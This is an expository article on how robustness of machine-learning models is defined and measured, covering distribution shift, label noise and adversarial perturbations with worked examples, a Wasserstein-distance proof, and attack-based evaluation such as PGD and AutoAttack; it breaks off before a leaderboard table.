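# Defining the test distribution in robustness evaluation: adversarial perturbations, distribution shift and label noise

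## What a robustness claim compares

Robustness in machine learning is a model's ability to keep working acceptably on data that differ from the data its developers used to build and test it. Evidence of robustness therefore consists of two results, one on ordinary test data and one on other data. The meaning of a robustness claim depends on how the evaluators chose the other data and how they used the two results.

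Here, a model, f, is a function from inputs to outputs that a computer has fitted to examples. A classifier, for instance, might take a chest X-ray, x, and return one of two labels, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A tester scores the model by comparing its output with a reference label, y, which comes from whoever assembled the data and may be wrong. A loss function, ℓ(f(x), y), turns the comparison into a number. The simplest, 0-1 loss, is 0 when f(x) matches y and 1 when it does not.

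### Risk, and the two parts of a distribution

A test set is a finite sample, and its interest lies in the cases outside it. Statisticians therefore treat each test pair as a draw from a probability distribution. Call the distribution of inputs and correct labels behind the ordinary test set the clean distribution, P. The risk of a model on P is its expected loss:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

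With 0-1 loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. P is unknown, so testers average the loss over the samples they have. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give three conditions under which this average is a valid measure of the risk. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The samples must be independent draws from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there must be enough of them. For example, a classifier that errs on 100 of 1,000 test images has an estimated error rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 12%. With ten times as many images and the same error rate, the interval would narrow to about 9.4% to 10.6%.

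All of this concerns P. Applying it to the cases a model meets in use requires the further assumption, often false, that those cases also come from P. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained X-ray classifiers on data from some hospitals and tested them on data from others. They call the assumption that the test set reflects the data a model will encounter elsewhere an "underlying premise" of ordinary testing. A robustness test does not rely on that premise and scores the model on a second distribution, Q.

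Q can differ from P in two places, because any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors into two parts:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first part, p(x), determines which inputs occur and how often. The second, p(y|x), determines how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose that at one hospital 10 of every 100 X-rays look cloudy, and that 80% of the cloudy ones and none of the clear ones are labelled "pneumonia". A classifier that predicts pneumonia for every cloudy X-ray and no clear ones has an error rate of 2%. At a second hospital, the patients are sicker and 50 of every 100 X-rays are cloudy, but the labelling is the same. Only p(x) has changed, and the same classifier has an error rate of 10%. At a third hospital, the patients are the same as at the first, but staff label every cloudy X-ray as pneumonia. Only p(y|x) has changed from the first hospital, and the classifier's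 error rate is zero.

In practice, p(x) and p(y|x) often both differ between hospitals. Most of the X-rays that Zech and colleagues had from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while those from Indiana University's network all came from outpatients, so p(x) differed. p(y|x) differed too, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai data counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Pneumonia made up 34.2% of the Mount Sinai dataset and 1.0% of the Indiana dataset. If a model's score changes between the two sites, we can't tell from the score alone which difference caused the change.

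### A definition with four parts

The most general definition of robustness in this literature comes from two philosophers of science. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat it as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. Two further terms make the relation definite. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

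$$d(T,\; T|_{do(M=m)}) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D$$

where d is some measure of distance and do(M = m), a notation from causal inference, means setting the modifier to m. Nobody has to carry out every such change. It is enough that the target would stay within the tolerance if they did.

One of the X-ray classifiers, which Zech and colleagues trained on data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, can fill all four slots. The target is its AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The modifier is the hospital system that supplies the X-rays, the domain is Mount Sinai and Indiana, and the tolerance, picked here for illustration, is 0.05. The AUC was 0.750 on new NIH patients, 0.725 at Indiana and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The drop of 0.025 at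 Indiana is within the tolerance, but the drop of 0.055 at Mount Sinai exceeds it, so the classifier is not robust over this domain. It would be robust if the domain excluded Mount Sinai or the tolerance were 0.06. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain and tolerance to the user, and they expect a much tighter tolerance for a clinical tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

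Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for auditing in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They require a claim to name the system, the conditions, and the behaviour together with a criterion for accepting it. They add that evidence under one kind of change does not establish robustness under every other kind. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy under random noise of a stated severity. This minimum applies only to the result on Q, whereas a tolerance, in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, limits the difference between the results on Q and P, so a model can satisfy either one and fail the other.

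### Level, drop and worst case

"This model is robust" may be a claim about at least three quantities: the level, which is the risk on Q, $R_Q(f)$; the drop in performance from P to Q, $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$; and the worst case, which is the highest risk over a family of second distributions, $\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f)$. People easily switch between them because all three use the same test results. Two invented models show how much the three quantities can differ.

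| | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q₁ | Drop from P to Q₁ | Accuracy on Q₂ | Worst of Q₁ and Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 75% | 75% |

Model A is more accurate than model B on Q₁, although its accuracy falls further from its clean score. A is therefore the better choice for use on Q₁ alone. The drop measures how much the clean score overstates accuracy on Q₁, which is 15 points for A and 4 for B. If Q₂ is also possible and the buyer wants a guaranteed minimum accuracy across both distributions, B is the better choice.

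Level and drop conflict whenever the model with the better clean score keeps its lead on Q but the lead shrinks, as A's does here, from 13 points to 2. If the lead reverses, level and drop agree. This happened in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control. A policy called FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of ordinary trials, against 93.3% for its rival π0.5. When the testers changed conditions while the robot was working, FastWAM succeeded in 70.1% of trials and π0.5 in 73.8%, so π0.5 had both the higher level and the smaller drop.

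The size of a drop also depends on the scale used to measure it. A model that goes from 99% to 97% accuracy loses 2 points, but its error rate triples. One that goes from 80% to 76% loses 4 points, but its error rate rises by only a fifth. The choice of d in the definition above sets this scale, and papers seldom justify it. Effective robustness refines the drop by comparing a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy that a trend across other models predicts from its clean accuracy.

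Freiesleben and Grote define robustness by the worst-case drop in performance. Every state in the domain counts equally, however unlikely, so a single outlier is enough for a model to fail. They therefore see little sense in a domain that includes everything, since some distribution will always defeat a given model. The family of distributions may be a handful of hospitals or every subpopulation above a certain size. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) used subpopulations to test clinical risk models against changes in how doctors ordered tests, measuring each model on the fraction of the data where it did worst. As that fraction shrank, a model built for stability outperformed a conventional one, and the difference was significant at a tenth of the data or less. But each model had its own worst tenth, so the two figures may describe different patients. The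 conventional model also beat qSOFA, an existing bedside score, at every fraction tested, and a hospital with only qSOFA might reasonably care more about that result.

The hospital data include a real case where the level of performance and the drop in performance conflict. Zech and colleagues also trained one classifier on data from Mount Sinai and another on pooled data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested all three on data from Indiana.

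| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at Indiana | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.046 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 | 0.116 |

The pooled model ranks best at Indiana by level and the NIH model worst, but ranking by drop exactly reverses the order. The evidence for either ranking is weak, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the confidence intervals there overlap widely (0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled model, 0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH one). The pooled model's large drop is also suspect because pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A model could therefore achieve most of the pooled model's 0.931 without using any information about the lungs. The pooled model had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients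 alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Its 0.815 at Indiana is not a drop from either figure, so the size of a drop depends on the choice of P as much as on the choice of Q.

It also depends on which model supplies the baseline. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, trained newer X-ray models on data from a Boston hospital and tested them on data from the NIH and from Stanford. At the higher of two image resolutions, the gaps were only 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUC (on a scale of 100). These gaps can't be compared with the 2018 figures to show progress, because the two studies used different baselines. Zech and colleagues tested the same model at different hospitals, while the 2026 study compared each model with a second one trained on the target hospital's own data. Its gaps therefore measure how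 much AUC is lost by training elsewhere. An advantage of this design is that harder cases at a hospital lower both models' scores, so they aren't mistaken for a failure of robustness. The best model scored higher at Stanford (80.7) than on the NIH data (78.3), but its gap was also larger at Stanford (2.6 points against 1.0).

### Whether a poor but steady model is robust

If robustness means only that performance doesn't drop, a model that always performs badly can be robust. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accept this in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*. They write that "robustness is orthogonal to performance" and that a model which does very badly on both training and test data still counts as robust, since it was consistent. Freiesleben and Grote's formula alone would also count such a model as robust, but they exclude it with a separate requirement that good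 performance under the original conditions is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, object on practical grounds that "a weak predictor can degrade little simply because it had little to lose". Their benchmark tests models that predict where road users will go next and reports two scores. Quality is the error of a deliberately naive predictor, which sees neither the map nor other traffic, divided by the model's error. Stability is the model's error on a random split of the data divided by its error on a split that reserves unusual scenes for testing. Both scores combine results on familiar and reserved scenes, and higher is better.

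The rankings by quality and stability were "close to inverses of one another". Averaged over three benchmarks, the model Wayformer had the best quality score (2.80) and came fourth of five on stability (0.95), while the naive predictor was last on quality and first on stability (1.03). On the benchmark that held back safety-critical scenes, the naive predictor's error in final position rose by 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres, while Wayformer's rose by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 metres. Although its error grew less, the naive predictor was still too inaccurate to use in a car.

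But the inversion depends heavily on one of the three benchmarks. On the split by road layout, the naive predictor scored 1.19 on stability, and its final-position errors were about a quarter lower than on the random split, for both familiar and held-back scenes. Because errors also fell on familiar scenes, that score is hardly evidence of resistance to shift. On the other two benchmarks the predictor scored 0.95, which would place it fourth. The case for separate scores still holds, because a stability score that rises on easier data makes a separate measure of quality even more necessary.

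*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) defines robustness as consistent outputs on inputs with the same meaning, and finds that it rises with benchmark performance, with a slope of 1.05. The rise is larger than high success rates alone would produce. This is compatible with the findings of Navarro and colleagues, who use a different target, average error. Average error can stay the same while individual answers change. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on both P and Q may fail on quite different cases in each. Accuracy can also change while the outputs stay the same. A classifier that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray is perfectly robust if the target is its predictions, but not if the target is its accuracy, which would be 99.0% on the Indiana data and 65.8% on the Mount Sinai data.

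Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) go furthest in this direction in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*. They argue that accuracy lacks a theoretical justification as a measure of robustness, and propose a measure of agreement that needs no labels. That would be convenient where reference labels on Q are scarce or doubtful. But a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier also has to know how often it is right at that hospital, which requires labels.

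## Three ways to construct the second distribution

Adversarial perturbation, distribution shift and label noise each turn the clean distribution, P, into a second distribution, Q, but they change different parts of it.

An adversary takes a draw (x, y) from P and replaces x with an input from a perturbation set U(x), the altered versions of x that the tester allows. This set is often a ball containing every input within a distance ε of x, where ε is the adversary's budget. The label y stays the same. The adversary also cannot change the probability of the original draw, so it cannot make inputs that the model handles badly come up more often. If T(x, y) is the input the adversary picks, Q is the distribution of the pairs (T(x, y), y).

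The adversary picks after seeing the model. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), for instance, the adversary has access to both the learned model and the test point. Q therefore differs from one model to the next. The usual summary is the adversarial risk, the expected loss when every point takes its worst allowed version:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x' \in U(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

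Here sup, the supremum, is the highest loss in the set, or the value the losses approach if none is highest. With 0-1 loss, robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk. Testers estimate robust accuracy by running attacks, which may miss a perturbed input that the model misclassifies, so the estimate can be too high.

A distribution shift changes p(x), p(y|x) or both. It can also change the class frequencies, p(y), without changing the distribution of inputs within each class. Q comes from the conditions in which the model is used, or from data a tester picks to represent them, and it is the same for every model tested. Some authors, such as Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, use the term more broadly to include cases where an adversary picks a whole distribution near P after observing the model. Here it covers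 only shifts that do not depend on the model.

Label noise keeps p(x) and redraws the labels. A noise rule, N(ỹ | x, y), gives the probability that the reference label ỹ replaces the correct label y:

$$q(x, \tilde{y}) = p(x) \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, N(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$$

Careless annotators or an experimenter may introduce the noise N, and this does not involve the model. Formally, N changes p(y|x), so the same Q can describe either label noise or a shift. The changed labels are correct for the new setting if they come from a shift, and incorrect if they come from noise.

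| | Adversarial perturbation | Distribution shift | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Each input, within its perturbation set | Inputs, class frequencies, or labels given inputs | Reference labels |
| What stays fixed | The label and the weight of each original point | Whatever the shift leaves alone | The distribution of inputs |
| Who chooses Q | An adversary who has seen the model | Circumstances, or a tester imitating them | Annotators or an experimenter |
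| Does Q depend on the model? | Yes | No | No |

### Five points on a line

Suppose the input is a single number x and the correct label is its sign. The model's boundary is slightly too far to the right, so it answers "plus" only when x exceeds 0.2. P has five points.

| x | Correct label | Model's answer | Weight in P | Weight after a shift | Version within 0.4 that the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
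| −3 | minus | minus | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |
| −0.5 | minus | minus | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |
| 0.1 | plus | minus | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 itself |
| 0.5 | plus | plus | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | plus | plus | 0.38 | 0.20 | none |

On P the model is wrong only at 0.1, so its clean accuracy is 98%. An adversary who may move each point by up to 0.4 can also move 0.5 to 0.1, where the model predicts "minus". The points at −3 and 3 are too far from the boundary for such a move to cause an error, and −0.5 can be moved only as far as −0.1, where the model is still right. The adversarial risk is therefore 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, and robust accuracy is 88%.

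The shift in the table changes how often some inputs occur, but not the inputs themselves. It raises the weight of input 0.1 from 0.02 to 0.20 and lowers the weight of input 3 from 0.38 to 0.20, perhaps because borderline cases are more common at a new site. Accuracy falls to 80%, even though the model gives the same answer to every input as before.

For label noise, let each label flip with probability 0.2, regardless of the input. The model scores a point when it is right and the label has survived, or when it is wrong and the label has flipped to match:

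$$0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.788$$

Its accuracy is 78.8%. The three scores do not measure difficulty on a single scale, because a perfect rule ("plus" whenever x exceeds 0) would score 98% under the attack, 100% after the shift and 80% with the noisy labels.

Inputs can also move without an adversary. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) describes perturbation by a transition kernel, a rule that assigns to each x a probability distribution over replacements. If the rule doesn't depend on the model, every model is tested on the same Q. Suppose each point in the example moves by an amount drawn uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4. The point at 0.5 then lands in the model's "minus" region one time in eight, and the point at 0.1 lands in its "plus" region three times in eight. With the original labels, accuracy is 97.5%, compared with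 88% when an adversary chooses the moves from the same range.

Tibo and colleagues also bound the accuracy under such random moves when the tester scores each answer against the correct label at the new position. The model can be wrong there only if it was wrong before the move, the correct label changed, or the model's answer changed. Accuracy on the new distribution is therefore at least the clean accuracy minus the probabilities of the two kinds of change. In the example, those probabilities are 0.75% and 2%, so accuracy is at least 95.25%. The actual accuracy is 98.25%, slightly above the clean accuracy, because the noise moves some of the weight at 0.1 out of the interval where the model errs.

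Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. For this reason, they recommend worst-case analysis even where nobody intends harm.

### Adversarial risk as a worst case over distributions

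An adversary who moves individual points also changes the distribution, as a shift does. The attack in the example leaves 0.12 of the weight at 0.1 and none at 0.5. A shift that made 0.1 more common at the expense of 0.5 would give the same Q. In general, adversarial risk equals the highest ordinary risk over all distributions within a certain distance of P. Proving this requires a distance that limits how far each point may move.

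Picture P as heaps of sand along a line, each as large as its probability. To turn P into Q, someone has to carry sand from place to place. A coupling is a complete plan for doing so: it lists how much goes from each x to each x'. Every plan has a longest carry. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is the longest carry under the plan that keeps it as short as possible. For two distributions of inputs, μ and ν,

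$$W_\infty(\mu, \nu) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(\mu,\nu)}\; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi} d(x, x')$$

where Π(μ, ν) is the set of couplings, inf (infimum) is the lowest value or the limit from above, and ess sup is the largest distance once we ignore moves of total probability zero.

The shifted distribution in the example is at distance 2.9 from P. Some of the probability added at 0.1 can come from 0.5, but only 0.10 is available there, so the rest has to come from 3. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 could not produce this distribution. An adversary with a budget of 2.9 could also produce much worse ones, because it could successfully attack every point except −3 and reduce accuracy to 40%.

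The labels need separate treatment. If the distance compared only inputs, a distribution with the same inputs and every label reversed would be at distance zero from P, and the model's accuracy on it would be 2%. So we keep a separate set of heaps for each label. Write P_y for the distribution of inputs with label y under P, and Q_y for the same under Q. The family of distributions open to the adversary is then

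$$\mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon = \{\,Q : q(y) = p(y) \text{ and } W_\infty(P_y, Q_y) \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } y\,\}$$

Mehrabi and colleagues impose the same restriction by making the distance infinite for any change of label, so any finite limit on the distance rules out label changes. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) states the equivalence for 0-1 loss and any distance on the inputs. This statement constrains only the distribution of inputs, so it holds only if each input keeps its original label when perturbed.

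The claim to prove is

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\varepsilon} R_Q(f) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

First, no Q in the family has a higher risk than the right-hand side. For any such Q and each label y, there is a coupling of P_y and Q_y that moves no point further than ε. (The definition of W∞ only guarantees couplings that move points at most ε + δ, for any δ > 0, but *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a theorem that some coupling always attains the infimum.) Draw a label y from p(y), then a pair (x, x') from the coupling for y. Then (x, y) follows P, and (x', y) follows Q. Because x' lies within ε of x, the loss at x' is at most the worst loss in the ball around x. Averaging over all draws gives the inequality.

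For the other direction, let T(x, y) be an input that maximizes the loss over the ε-ball around x, and let Q* be the distribution of (T(x, y), y). Pairing each (x, y) with (T(x, y), y) is a coupling that preserves labels and moves no input further than ε, so Q* belongs to the family. Its risk is the average of the worst losses, which is the right-hand side. If the loss has no maximum on some ball, we can choose a point whose loss is within δ of the supremum and let δ shrink to zero. Both inequalities hold, so the two sides are equal.

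With five points there is nothing more to check. On a continuous space, the worst loss in a ball is a supremum over infinitely many points and may not have a well-defined average, and there may be no way to choose T for all inputs at once that still yields a probability distribution. Three papers give conditions that rule this out:

- Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove both directions for a finite or countable set of labels. They let the adversary move points at random, which avoids the need for a single worst version.
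- Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that on any complete, separable metric space it is enough for the loss to be "upper semi-analytic" in x, provided probabilities are extended to a slightly larger class of sets. The condition covers every Borel function, and so practically any loss that someone would write down. They also show that a worst distribution exists if the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby.
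- Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, assume bounded data, a continuous loss and a continuous model. They construct T and Q* directly, and their labels may be real numbers, as in regression.

The result is also standard in distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research that plans for the worst distribution in a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states it as a proposition and notes that the worst-case loss on the right-hand side is the one used in adversarial training, where a model learns from examples perturbed by an attack.

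The equality depends on W∞. More familiar Wasserstein distances limit an average instead, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains, so an adversary can move some points less and others further. Suppose the average move in the example may be up to 0.4. Moving all the weight at 0.5 down to 0.2 uses 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 of this, and moving all the weight at −0.5 just past 0.2 uses 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07. The remaining 0.30 is enough to move a weight of about 0.107 from 3 down to 0.2, a distance of 2.8. Accuracy falls to about 67%, compared with 88% when each point may move at most 0.4.

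Pydi and Jog (2019) prove that an adversary with such an average budget is always at least as strong as one who can move each point by at most the same ε. A guarantee against the stronger adversary therefore also holds against the weaker one, but it may be needlessly pessimistic. For linear classifiers, for example, Khim and Loh (2019) find in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* that the bound from Wasserstein robustness is loose when a good robust classifier exists.

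### Moves across the true boundary

If the budget in the five-point example rises to 0.8, the points 0.1 and 0.5 still count as errors, and a perturbation can now move −0.5 to 0.3, where the model predicts "plus". The label is still "minus", so the tester counts this as an error too. This one point accounts for the entire drop in robust accuracy from 88% to 78%.

But 0.3 is positive, so the model's answer there is correct. The point has crossed the true boundary at 0 but kept its original label. Carlini and colleagues note that limits on perturbation size depend on the assumption that small changes don't alter the true class. A budget of 0.8 violates that assumption for the point at −0.5.

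One could instead score each answer against the correct label at the new position. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes this "error region" risk from "corrupted instance" risk, which keeps the original label. A third version, "prediction change" risk, depends only on whether the model's own answer changes. At a budget of 0.8, the point −0.5 would still count as an error under the error region rule, because the adversary could move it to 0.1, where the correct label is "plus" and the model answers "minus". The error region and corrupted instance rules agree at budgets of 0.4 and 0.8, but not in between.

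| Budget | Model, original label | Model, correct label at new position | Perfect rule, original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 78% | 78% |

With a budget of 0.6, a perturbation can move the point at −0.5 to 0.1 but not to 0.2. The model answers "minus" throughout that range, which matches the original label but is wrong once the point passes 0. The perfect rule changes its answer there and is marked wrong under the original label. The flawed model therefore scores ten percentage points higher than the perfect rule with original labels, even though the perfect rule scores 100% at any budget with correct labels.

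Pydi and Jog (2022) keep the original labels and accept that even the best possible classifier can have positive adversarial risk. Zero risk requires the two classes to be at least 2ε apart. In the example, the nearest points with different labels are −0.5 and 0.1, which are 0.6 apart, so a classifier can be perfect under attack only if the budget is below 0.3. With a budget of 0.8, the best achievable robust accuracy is 90%. A model that predicts "plus" whenever x exceeds −1.5 achieves this but misclassifies −0.5 on clean data.

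The difficulty also arises in real data. Pydi and Jog (2019) calculated the lowest possible adversarial risk for four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR10. The values were above zero, so no classifier could be completely accurate under the attacks they considered, even on its own training set.

### Whether two attacked models take the same test

An adversary who adapts to each model gives each model its own Q. One could object that robust accuracies are then not comparable, just as two students' marks are not comparable if they sat different exams. The five points show that this objection is partly right. Let f be the model from the example, and let g be a second model that answers "plus" when x exceeds −0.2. With a budget of 0.4, the attack on f moves 0.5 to 0.1, while the attack on g moves −0.5 to −0.1 and 0.1 to −0.3.

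| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the Q built against f | Accuracy on the Q built against g | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 98% | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| g | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

Testing both models on the same distribution doesn't make the comparison fairer, even though the two attacks produce different distributions. g leads by 12 percentage points on the distribution built against f, and f leads by 10 on the one built against g.

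The same problem appears in larger experiments. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports tests of 18 pretrained language models on examples filtered to be hard for one chosen model. Performance dropped disproportionately for models fine-tuned from that same pretrained model, and the ranking changed depending on which model was used for filtering. Although such a test set is fixed and the same for every model, it reflects the weaknesses of the model used to filter it.

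The Wasserstein result answers the objection. Every model faces the same family of distributions, 𝒬_ε, which depends only on P and the budget. Robust accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy over that family, so the tied scores of 88% for f and g measure the same thing, even though the two models reach them on different distributions in the family. In the analogy, the examiner uses one question bank for everybody and looks for each student's weakest answers. The same happens without an adversary, as with the clinical risk models that each had their own worst tenth of patients.

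*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the rates measure them validly. It gives the analogy of a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Robust accuracies for different budgets or perturbation sets are likewise not comparable, because the families differ.

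For classifiers with two labels and 0-1 loss, Pydi and Jog prove that the family contains a single distribution that is hard for every classifier, though only in a limited sense. They treat the problem as a game between an adversary, who picks Q from the family, and a designer, who picks the classifier. Neither gains by choosing second. There is a Q on which the best classifier's error rate equals the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls such minimax theorems a central tool for studying whether training on a convenient substitute loss also yields low adversarial risk.

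In the example with a budget of 0.8, the adversary can build this Q by moving −0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 all to 0. The point 0 then has a weight of 0.12 labelled "plus" and 0.10 labelled "minus", so no classifier can score above 90% on Q, which matches the best robust accuracy found above. But the model f scores 88% on this Q, while its robust accuracy is only 78%. The shared distribution determines the best achievable robust accuracy, but testing any other classifier on it can badly underestimate how vulnerable that classifier is. To compare two ordinary models, testers still have to search for the worst case of each.

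The reply depends on the search succeeding. If an attack finds the worst versions for one model and misses them for another, the reported scores measure different quantities, even though the family is the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to design attacks around the details of each defence, and regard tests with unadapted attacks as "of very limited utility". On this view, a fair comparison requires different attacks for different models, all within the agreed perturbation set. Tibo and colleagues define robustness as a property of the model and the classification problem, which the success rate of a particular attack only approximates. In practice, the quality of this approximation often varies. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that published attacks differ in their success criteria, in the correctness of their code and in how much computation they receive.

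## Adversarial perturbations: each test point at its worst

To measure robust accuracy, a tester specifies what the adversary may know and change, defines the set of allowed perturbations, and runs attacks on every test point. A point counts as correct only if the model classifies the original correctly and every attack on it fails. The resulting percentage means little without a record of the choices made at each step.

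### The threat model

A threat model specifies the adversary's goal, knowledge and abilities. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use a typical one for image classifiers. Their adversary acts only once the model is in use, so it cannot alter the training data or the learned parameters. It has "white-box" access, so it knows the architecture, the parameters, the defence and the gradients (how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly). A "black-box" adversary sees only the model's outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular answer.

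The adversary may add a perturbation δ to an image x as long as its size, ‖δ‖ₚ, is at most ε. The norm determines which perturbations count as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, ℓ2 is straight-line distance, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values that change.

Most published comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual budgets as 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An adversary who changes one value by 0.4 stays within the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets but far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. One who changes all 3,072 values by 0.03 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but exceeds the other two, with an ℓ2 size of 1.66 and an ℓ1 size of 92. A model that resists one of these adversaries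 may therefore fail against the other.

### Upper and lower bounds

Nobody can check every allowed version of an image. Even a small greyscale digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, as Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees*. An attack therefore searches. The basic method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at or near the original image and repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign} \nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_t,\, y)\big)$$

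L is a smooth substitute for 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient. Each step changes every pixel value by η in the direction that raises L, and the projection Π_ε moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps.

Finding a misclassified version of a test point proves that the point is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. The share of points still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Formal verification tries to prove that the model classifies every allowed version of a point correctly. The share of points with such a proof is a lower bound, because some points without one may also be robust.

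On one CIFAR-10 network that Jung and Szyller trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that makes such proofs easier, the verifier certified 25.8% of test images at 8/255. The network classified 35.9% of clean test images correctly, and PGD broke 14.8% of those, which left about 30.6% of the whole test set. True robust accuracy therefore lies between roughly 26% and 31%. This narrow range comes with much lower clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training gives. A similar network trained that way reached 84.2% on clean images and 49.4% under attack, but the 49.4% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

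According to Mu and Lim, the gap between the two bounds is often large, and a ranking of models by accuracy under attack may not match their ranking by true robust accuracy. One reason is that developers often train a model against an attack much like the one in the test.

A single misclassified version inside a certified region disproves the certificate, but one failure would not refute a figure such as 49.4%, which already allows for thousands. Certificates also depend on the software that issues them. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a test suite that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

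### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual standard for finding the upper bound is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It has no settings for the evaluator to tune and combines four attacks, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are forms of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One raises the usual training loss, while the other targets specific wrong classes with a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches. It needs no gradients, so it serves as a check on gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but the misclassified versions still exist.

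The four attacks run in sequence, and a point fails if any of them succeeds. Talluri recounts that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models this way, robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models on the basis of AutoAttack. These are its two leading entries for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

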